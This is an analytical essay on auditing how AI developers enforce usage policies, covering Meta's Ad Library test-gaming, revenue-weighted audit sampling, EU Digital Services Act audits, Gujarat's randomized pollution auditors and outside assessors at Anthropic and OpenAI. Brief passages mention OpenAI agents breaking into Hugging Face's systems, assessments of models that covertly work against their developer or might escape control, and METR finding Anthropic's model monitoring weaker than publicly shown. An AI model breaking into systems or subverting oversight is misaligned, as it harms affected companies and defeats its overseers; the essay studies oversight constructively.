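A company can pass a test by improving its conduct, or by improving only the part that testers look at. Meta did some of both when it deleted the scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find in its Ad Library. Interaksyon reports that Meta's staff had realized regulators were using Ad Library searches as a "simple test" of how well the company fought scams. Internally, staff described the work as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

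For other countries, Meta built a "vast keyword list" meant to mimic regulators' searches. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so scams it had already blocked no longer appeared in searches. Any ad that came up in a new search went through Meta's enforcement checks again. Managers proposed removing keyword search, but Meta decided against it because it feared regulators' reaction.

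Stone, Meta's spokesman, said it was disingenuous to call this misleading, because fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He is right that deleting a scam ad protects people, whatever the motive. Rechecking an ad whenever someone finds it is also a sensible precaution.

His argument fails as a defense of the measurement, though. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads, and 600 contain words that regulators search for. If Meta deletes those 600, it removes 6% of the scams, but the regulators see a 100% drop in their search results. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". The regulators could have avoided this by drawing ads at random from the whole library instead of searching for the most obvious terms.

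An AI developer could do the same thing with less effort. After a report on teddy bears, it could add a question about toys to its sign-up form. After a study of custom GPTs, it could remove the ones published as examples. These would be real improvements, but the next test's results would then overstate how well the developer enforces its policies as a whole.

Testers can keep some cases secret to check whether a developer has improved its enforcement or only learned to handle published tests. Suppose they write 120 scripts covering a dozen rules, randomly split them in half, and test both halves. The developer fails 40% of the time on each. The testers publish the first half and test both again six months later. If the failure rate falls to 5% on both halves, the developer's enforcement has improved. If it falls to 5% on the published half but only to 38% on the secret one, the developer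 has mostly learned to handle the published scripts.

Once testers publish a script, they should write a new one to measure progress. They should also vary the test dates, since a developer that expects a test every November, before the holiday toy reports, could add reviewers just for that month. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should protect their criteria from gaming. Testers can still publish their method, sample sizes and failure rates, and give the developer the full record of any case it disputes.

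Testers also need their own evidence, because an AI developer controls the account pages and messages its customers see. Meta had similar control over the library that regulators used to judge it, and could change what a search returned. A tester who saves every request, answer and warning with its date can show a year later that an account stayed open for 30 days, even if the developer has since closed it.

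## Auditing a developer's enforcement records

Someone with access to a developer's billing records, enforcement logs and internal messages can find out how it treats a customer that pays it $20 million a year, but an outside tester can't. In an external audit, a person or firm from outside the company examines these records and reports a conclusion to others, such as regulators or investors. The company could still mislead the auditor by leaving out some records, since it is the one that keeps them.

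### Finding every paying customer

The billing system is a better place to start an audit than the enforcement team's database, because companies rarely lose track of who pays them. The enforcement database may omit customers that the team never looked at or that a manager exempted.

The auditor adds up what every customer paid and checks the total against the revenue in the company's financial statements, which a financial auditor has examined separately. Then the auditor matches each paying customer to an account in the enforcement system. If the developer's revenue is $10 billion and the matched customers paid $9.2 billion, the developer has to explain the other $800 million. Much of it might come from cloud companies that don't identify their own customers. But if $50 million came from accounts that someone had removed from monitoring, no sample of enforcement cases would have included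 those accounts.

The auditor next draws a sample weighted by revenue, picking individual dollars and including the accounts that paid them. Taking every ten-millionth dollar from a random starting point gives 1,000 selections from $10 billion. Every customer that paid at least $10 million is certain to be selected, while one that paid $100,000 has a 1% chance. The auditor also draws some small accounts at random for comparison, and copies the logs for the whole sample before telling the enforcement team which accounts are in it.

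### Re-judging cases and finding exceptions

The auditor's reviewers decide whether each sampled customer broke the rules and when the developer first had a credible warning. They shouldn't see the customer's name, its invoices or the developer's verdict. They should also see the same number of requests from every account, because traffic volume could identify a large customer.

The sample should include accounts that the developer cleared or never investigated, because favoritism can begin before anyone confirms a violation. If a salesperson persuades a reviewer to clear a large customer, that customer won't appear on any list of violators. Suppose the auditor finds violations at 30 of 100 cleared large accounts but only 5 of 100 cleared small ones. The developer would then have to explain why it wrongly cleared higher-paying customers more often.

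The auditor also lists every customer that received special treatment, such as a private permission in its contract, a higher ban threshold, or a manager's decision to overrule a reviewer. Each entry should include who approved the exception, when, why, and how much the customer pays. The company might leave some exceptions off its own list, so the auditor should search the enforcement software for rules that name particular customers, and the logs for accounts that crossed an automatic threshold without consequence. Meta's special protection for its 11 main Chinese resellers would have shown up in this search as flagged ads that stayed online.

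Logs can show that a case stalled, but often not why, so the auditor reads the messages that sales and enforcement staff exchanged about a sample of stalled cases and some that ended quickly. Salespeople may object to every account closure, and an objection that reviewers ignored is evidence that the reviewers are independent.

A revenue guardrail may not appear in any case file, so the auditor also looks in budgets, quarterly targets, proposals for new detection tools and enforcement managers' bonus plans. Payment data can also point to one. Under a limit like Meta's $135 million per half-year, the revenue lost to closures would rise toward the limit and then level off, even as confirmed cases kept increasing. If it leveled off at about the same amount in several half-years, the auditor would have good reason to ask staff about an unwritten limit.

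With help from a few executives, the auditor can also plant test accounts that outsiders couldn't afford. The sales system can list an invented customer as paying $20 million a year, as long as the company keeps the entry out of its real accounts. The auditor sends harmless violations from that account and from an invented small customer, and compares how the company responds. The test can also reveal incomplete logs, for example if the auditor sends 300 forbidden requests and only 240 appear.

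Finally, the auditor traces customers the developer has banned. If Lark Street was spending $8,000 a month before its ban and a reseller's purchases rise by about that much the week after, the auditor can ask the reseller who its new customer is. The timing could be a coincidence, but the same payment card or nearly identical instructions to the model would be much stronger evidence that the new customer is Lark Street.

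### Comparing 100 large violators with 300 others

Suppose a developer confirmed 4,000 violators last year. The auditor examines the 100 that paid the most and a random 300 of the rest. Within 30 days of the first credible warning, the developer closed 55% of the 100 large accounts and 90% of the 300 others, a gap of 35 percentage points.

The developer could still truthfully announce that it closed about 89% of all violators' accounts within 30 days, because most violators have small accounts. But if the large violators paid an average of $300,000 a month and the others $2,000, the accounts it closed in time would represent only about 62% of the violators' payments.

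The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor examined all 100 of the largest violators, so only the figure for the other violators has a sampling error, which is about 3 points either way. Even if we treat the 100 as a sample of how the developer usually handles large customers, the gap is still between about 25 and 45 points.

The developer may have spared large accounts for the innocent reason that only one of their many users had broken a rule. The auditor can test this by checking whether the violation stopped, even if the account stayed open. Suppose the violations stopped within 30 days at 30 of the 45 large accounts that remained open, because the customer removed the employee responsible. The developer would then have stopped 85 of the 100 large violators in time. If it also stopped 6 of the 30 small violators whose accounts stayed open, the rate for small violators would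 be 92%, and the gap would shrink to 7 points, which could be chance. If the violations had stopped at only 5 of the 45 large accounts, the gap would still be 32 points.

Another test is to consider a customer's number of users separately from how much it pays. A university might have 2,000 users and pay very little, while a firm with three employees might spend millions on automated requests. The table shows two possible results, both consistent with the original 55 and 270 closures.

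| Violators examined | Number | Closed in 30 days if the number of users explains the gap | Closed in 30 days if revenue explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 payers, few users | 40 | 36 (90%) | 22 (55%) |
| Top 100 payers, many users | 60 | 19 (32%) | 33 (55%) |
| Others, few users | 285 | 265 (93%) | 257 (90%) |
| Others, many users | 15 | 5 (33%) | 13 (87%) |

Fifteen accounts are too few for a firm conclusion, so the auditor should sample more small customers with many users from the remaining 3,600. The auditor can also read all 45 files on the large accounts that stayed open. If Lark Street's file is among them, the innocent explanation does not apply to that firm, because its whole business is selling the dossiers.

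The list of 4,000 confirmed violators may make the developer's enforcement look stricter than it is. If the auditor's reviewers find another 20 large violators that the developer wrongly cleared and left open, the developer's closure rate for large violators falls from 55% to 46%. The auditor has to make the same correction for small accounts before comparing the two rates again.

### What EY checked at Meta

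Published audits of enforcement have been much narrower than this. In August 2020 Meta promised an independent assessment of its Community Standards Enforcement Report, which gives quarterly statistics on Facebook and Instagram. The accounting firm EY completed it in May 2022, covering the last quarter of 2021. Sarang's summary for Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, reports EY's findings that the company had calculated the statistics fairly and that its internal controls were working.

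EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). EY examined how Meta calculated five kinds of statistic: prevalence, the amount of content Meta acted on, the share of it that Meta found before users reported it, appeals, and restored content. According to Meta's list of controls (2022), the company checked that its systems for taking action, measuring and publishing agreed. It also calculated each statistic at least twice and investigated any difference above 0.1%.

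This assurance gave readers good reason to believe that Meta had counted correctly when it reported acting on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook. It was worth having because counting errors are common in large data systems. But Meta didn't mention billing records in its list of controls, and an auditor would need those to find a paying customer missing from the enforcement data.

EY also said explicitly that it gave no assurance that Meta had identified violations correctly or acted on them properly. If a reviewer wrongly cleared a post, Meta could still satisfy EY by counting that decision accurately.

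Meta reported that it had found 95.9% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. This isn't a detection rate, because it leaves out the hate speech Meta missed. If a company acts on 100 posts, finds 96 of them itself and misses another 900, it can report 96% even though it caught only a tenth of the violations. Meta's prevalence estimates partly address this problem, because they come from samples of all the content people viewed. At least two people reviewed each sample, but they applied Meta's own guidelines.

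The audit of Meta covered 14 categories of violation on Facebook, but not scam advertising. Meta acknowledged that "collusion or improper management overrides" could defeat its controls. An AI developer could commission the same kind of audit for its ban counts and receive a favorable opinion while Lark Street remained a customer.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent auditor check their compliance with the act at least once a year. That includes their duty under Article 14(4) to enforce their own terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Auditing that duty is very close to checking whether a company applies its usage policy equally to customers who pay a lot and those who pay little.

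X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), conducted by FTI Consulting, examined whether the social network met that duty. FTI found exemptions or special handling for some accounts, including those with more than 25,000 followers and those with gold or grey badges. It concluded there was "insufficient evidence of objectivity" but still rated X "positive with comments", meaning compliant with room for improvement.

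X may have had a good reason to send these accounts to specialists, since a popular account can attract many false reports. FTI could have tested this by comparing decisions on similar violations by accounts above and below 25,000 followers. For this duty, it relied on X's written statements, internal documents, public information and interviews, and was reassured by X's structured process. It did not report how often the privileged accounts escaped punishment or what they paid X.

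FTI could not gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively. It also noted that X had treated some information as commercially or legally privileged, which limited FTI's evidence in some areas.

Other auditors let companies choose the standard. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook mostly copied its criteria from the law and added Meta's own definitions of unclear terms where they existed. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook defines this as at least seven violations in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block in the affected country. Holznagel considered this surprisingly lenient, but found no case of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate. If an AI developer could define "prompt" action as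 closing an account within 180 days, it might pass an audit despite the 35-point gap in the example.

Still, outsiders learned Facebook's threshold because of the audit. Holznagel noted that the reports were useful for revealing such internal standards, which others can then criticize.

EY's audit of Google's app store, Google Play, had similar limits (Google, 2025). Google was responsible for interpreting the law and setting its own benchmarks. EY gave an overall negative opinion but no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the store's algorithms. If an audit of an AI developer had the same exclusion, it would leave out the classifiers, which do most of the detection.

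Auditors have also declined to judge whether platforms met some of their most important duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that an industry group advised auditors to withhold many conclusions on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. In the first round, they gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed and reduced the risks of their services. FTI gave a negative opinion on X, but X's next auditor, BDO, followed the group's advice.

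The European Commission provisionally found that AliExpress, an online marketplace, had not properly enforced its penalties against traders who repeatedly posted illegal products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, according to its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports that the Commission had looked at staffing, the effectiveness of detection and action against traders. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal. An auditor lacks the Commission's legal powers but could have examined the same three subjects.

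The overall results of DSA audits are weak evidence about enforcement. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every audit in the first round except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, and under the rules one failure makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, calculated that positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Companies may have improved, but these figures evidently leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion, since the positive, negative and "positive with comments" shares add up to 100% each year.

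The third round is now appearing. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the documents don't establish whether companies keep their users safe. But they also describe an auditor, FTI, that challenged its client's reasoning. Pornhub refused to verify the age of everyone visiting its site, arguing that age checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten their privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub has not changed its position.

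These audits will soon apply to an AI developer. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot the Commission put under the act's strictest rules. The obligations apply from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is unclear how far the rules cover ordinary chats that don't search the web. Lark Street sends its requests through an API, so an audit of ChatGPT is even less likely to cover them.

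### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies with the most advanced models. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. They would have access to information such as governance records and staff interviews, and would examine the whole organization instead of testing one model at a time.

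The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. At the highest level, they can rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

| Level | How Brundage and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, and a starting point for advanced AI developers generally |
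| 2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 and 4 | Not yet feasible; only level 4 can rule out serious deception |

Matching enforcement logs to billing records would suit the second level, because the auditor wouldn't have to accept the company's own list of accounts. But executives could still deceive the auditor by agreeing on an exception by telephone, or by selling access through a company whose accounts the auditor never sees.

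The proposal includes other protections against a company showing auditors only what it wants them to see. Auditors could choose their own measures and widen the audit when they find a problem. They would also monitor changes continuously, and each conclusion would expire once the assumptions behind it no longer held. For example, a conclusion about how quickly a developer closes accounts should expire if the developer doubles its ban threshold the following month.

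These audits would cover four kinds of risk, including intentional misuse of AI, so they should examine enforcement against customers who write malware or track dissidents. Rules about who may buy a model are harder to fit into those categories. For example, a barred company's subsidiary that wants invoice templates may pose no safety risk, but the developer would still lose revenue by enforcing its policy. The proposal's summary also doesn't list billing records among the kinds of access auditors would have. To cover the whole usage policy, auditors would need to review those records and the commercial terms, and compare how the developer treats large and small customers.

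Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied what auditors need to test AI models. They used a small neural network as a simulated auditor and measured how well it performed an audit with different combinations of model access, data and computing power. This showed when more of one resource could make up for less of another.

Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internal workings for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Some internal access was crucial for detecting lies by language models, but more access did not always help.

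None of these tasks involves checking what a company did about a customer, so an enforcement auditor can't use the results to decide how many records to request. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend their method to documentation and logs. One way would be to create records for an imaginary developer, hide some favoritism in them, and see which records auditors need to find it. Auditors can measure the gap in enforcement between large and small customers more precisely by examining more cases, but without the relevant messages, even thousands more may not reveal that a salesperson asked for a delay. Researchers could test how often extra cases make up for missing messages.

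Goyal and colleagues also describe how limited access can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They worked from seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A short, focused investigation may suit a single incident, but an enforcement auditor limited to seven questions could easily miss a revenue guardrail because nobody would know to ask about it.

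### Records that are private, missing or held by someone else

Much of the audit can be done without reading customers' prompts, which may contain medical records or business plans that customers have good reason to keep private. The auditor can check payments, dates, exceptions and closures using a code number for each customer. Reviewers need to read prompts only in sampled cases, and they can do so on the developer's premises without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly. If an audit does this, the auditor should choose the model and check some of its summaries against the originals, because the developer's own model could make the same mistakes as the developer's classifiers.

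Some of the records may no longer exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) identifies poor logging and incomplete documentation as major obstacles to auditing AI. Developers can also delete records deliberately and for legitimate reasons. OpenAI, for example, keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, so an auditor who arrived in December could not re-judge a case from March unless someone had saved the evidence. The auditor should therefore draw a small sample every month and store it securely until the annual review.

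That doesn't work for customers with zero data retention. If their contracts allow it, the developer could record when each request was made and its classifier score, but not its text. The auditor might then find that an account produced 5,000 high-risk scores and stayed open for 90 days. The scores could be wrong, so the auditor should also run test accounts under the same terms, using requests whose correct classification is known in advance. If even the scores are unavailable, the auditor should state how much revenue came from accounts that nobody could examine.

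Sales through cloud companies are harder to audit because the cloud company may have the customer's name, payment records and prompts. In early 2026, an audit of Anthropic's direct sales alone would have missed nearly half of its revenue. When it renews its contracts with cloud companies, the developer could require them to accept audits. A cloud company that refuses another firm's auditor could hire its own to apply the same tests and share the results. Financial auditors often rely on a similar arrangement when a company outsources its payroll. The two auditors would need to match banned customers across both companies, or a banned customer such as Lark Street could move from one company to the other without either auditor noticing.

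Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and publishing the exact score that triggers a ban would help violators stay below it. But an auditor can see the score and publish only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted version to the public.

When a developer withholds files, the auditor can calculate how much the missing files could change the result. Suppose the developer in the example withholds its files on 10 of the 100 largest violators, and the files on the other 90 show that it closed 50 of their accounts within 30 days. The closure rate for large violators must then be between 50% and 60%, compared with 90% for smaller violators. The gap would be at least 30 points even if the developer had closed all 10 of the undisclosed accounts within 30 days.

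## Choosing, paying and protecting the auditor

An auditor who finds that a developer kept Lark Street as a customer for eight months has to decide how bluntly to report it. If the developer chose the auditor and pays its fees, it may not hire the auditor again after a blunt report. The auditor then has a smaller version of the developer's own conflict of interest, because both lose money by being strict.

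### Drawing auditors by lot in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its dirtier factories have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The system had safeguards from the start. Auditors needed a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

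Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did not produce honest reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it gave them only a cursory review.

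The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly select about half of 473 factories for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the factory could neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the fee. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

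The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some factories under the old system, to check how honest those audits were. Auditors had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of them, often only just below it, where a reading attracts less attention than a suspiciously clean one. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common, at about 6% of audits.

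In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory was not its customer. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. An honest audit of an AI developer might change much less if nobody was ready to penalize the developer for what the audit revealed.

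### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every factory in the new system got them all at once, except for the accuracy bonus, which came later. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the bonus improved reporting further, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because they did not assign the bonus at random.

They argue that each change would have done less alone. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and kept inventing readings. Re-checks would have done little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business.

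Some invented figures show how the changes work together. Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from a developer and is sure that a harsh report would end the relationship. If a re-check has a one-in-five chance of exposing a softened report, the auditor profits on average from softening it unless exposure would cost more than $5 million. Now suppose someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, so a harsh report loses it no business. Softening the report might save it only $50,000 of work and argument, and a penalty of just over $250,000 would deter it. Independent assignment makes modest penalties effective, but they are still needed because the developer could offer the auditor a bribe or a job.

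Fixing the auditor's fee while still letting the company choose its auditor could make audits more lenient. Drivers in New York State choose where to have their car's emissions tested. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel found that testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state limited what stations could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete. Competitors aren't distributed at random, so other local differences may explain part of the pattern, but it is what one would expect if customers look for stations that will pass them.

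Credit rating agencies are a similar example. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency earned its fees from the companies it rated and the other from investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

Re-checks might work even better on an AI developer than they did in Gujarat. A factory's pollution can change between the first audit and the re-check, but two reviewers can examine identical copies of an account's records. If the first auditor clears 95 of 100 large customers and the second clears only 80, a change in the evidence can't explain the difference. They might still disagree honestly, because identifying a usage policy violation takes more judgment than measuring a pollutant. A bonus for agreement would tempt auditors to guess what the other reviewer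 would decide, so any bonus should depend on clear cases.

In Gujarat, about three in ten factories filed no audit report in a given year, under either system, although the regulator could close them for it. Some were probably exempt and others had shut down, but some apparently preferred to skip the audit and risk the penalty.

### Terms for the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No one assigns auditors to AI developers at random. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who should, for example, hold no equity in the company. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can still require METR to remove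 some kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms are better than METR had before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot study from which any participating company could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR also removed some details at companies' request without telling readers, when it did not consider those details highly relevant to its conclusions.

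OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, chief executive Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the program fell far short of that. Transluce, a nonprofit, agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

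The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it examines | What the developer can keep out of its reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Customer data, privileged material and other listed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |
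| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behavior | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of AI models, for an eleven-week assessment that ended in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An assessor that takes no fee can still lose its access, which may matter more than a fee to an organization whose purpose is to study the newest models.

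Some of OpenAI's terms would be a serious problem for an audit of enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a reviewer told an auditor that a salesperson had asked to delay Lark Street's case until the end of the quarter. Under Apollo's terms, the auditor could publish this only with OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as the salesperson's message. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or bear grudges. Apollo may also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least alert readers.

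### None of these assignments covers customers

The published descriptions of this work concern how AI models behave, not who pays for them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and test the systems that monitor for it. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. All four areas of study in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concern models that might subvert human control.

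METR's job at Anthropic is broader, and its staff might come across enforcement records. But Anthropic says the purpose of such access is to reach conclusions about the risks of building its models. Six outsiders could therefore have no reason to ask about Lark Street's account, even while working in the same building as the people who decide whether to close it.

The next auditors may not change this. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

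Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", a phrase that could cover many kinds of work. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has already presented its four assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and he finds the claim plausible. If the government agrees, OpenAI could meet the deadline without any outsider examining how it treats prohibited customers.

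A developer could close this gap by adding one assignment to an existing agreement: using billing records to compare how quickly the company acted against large and small violators. METR and the others may not want this work, since their staff are experts in AI models, not accounting. An accounting firm could do it instead under the same terms of access.

### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

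An outside reviewer can sometimes learn things the public can't without working inside the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement, with access only to the internal version of an August report. In that report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards.

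The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

The review shows that a careful reader of a developer's public account can form too favorable an impression, even when the developer is more open than most. It is not evidence that Anthropic fails to notice misbehaving customers, because the monitoring is for misbehaving models.

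METR found a second difference between the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. One leading indicator implied 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

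Anthropic's estimate resembles the Gujarat factory readings that fell just under the limit, though the comparison is partly unfair because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low and showed METR the private figures. A developer that must close an account within 30 days will have the same temptation to decide that a 31-day case began a day later, so an auditor should look for clusters of cases just inside any deadline.

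METR's access also came with limits on what readers could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers advance faster. That concern is legitimate, but the removal means the public has to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

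An audit of enforcement should need far fewer cuts. A rival can't build a better model by learning how quickly Anthropic closes large and small violators' accounts. The greater danger is that a developer might stretch the "customer data" category. Lark Street's name and prompts would belong in it, but the closure rates shouldn't, and the contract should specify this before the audit begins. If a group contained only two or three customers, the auditor could combine it with another so that nobody could identify them.

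### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

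METR's defenders can point out that it published doubts about Anthropic's monitoring and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed, which an evaluator unwilling to criticize the company would probably not have done. But readers can't tell from what METR published whether it withheld harsher criticism. In Gujarat too, a lenient auditor's report looked normal until someone measured the same chimney again.

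Of the two objections, revocable access seems to me the stronger one for enforcement work. Friends can disagree honestly, and experts in a young field are scarce enough that some social ties are unavoidable. But an auditor who finds a revenue guardrail shouldn't have to worry that the developer will cut off its access. A contract could fix the length of the audit, require payment in advance, and oblige the developer to explain publicly if it ends the work early.

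Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside evaluation but worries that talk of auditing is premature when companies make few standardized claims about risk and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape control. Without agreed measures, an audit amounts to one group's private judgment.

Cotra's argument applies much less to enforcement, because an auditor can measure delays and payments from ordinary business records. Although people will disagree about some violations, they won't disagree about whether Lark Street's card was charged in March. Enforcement is therefore a good place to try stricter rules on independence while researchers work out how to measure the risks that concern her.

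### Choosing between four kinds of auditor

Letting the developer choose its auditor is the quickest option, and the only one that needs no law or agreement among competitors. The developer can pick people it trusts with secrets, so it may show them more. But it can also shape the audit from the start. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible if a report would reveal a security flaw, but in an enforcement audit it would let the developer close embarrassing accounts first. The report should therefore give the figures as the auditor first found them.

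Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but restrict the developer's influence. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, follow standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's original safeguards were similar, and they failed when nobody re-measured the pollution, so the new body would have to re-examine accounts as well as the auditors' paperwork.

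Another option is to draw the auditor by lot from an approved list, as in Gujarat. One objection is that too few organizations are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, whereas METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. With only three or four firms on the list, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them.

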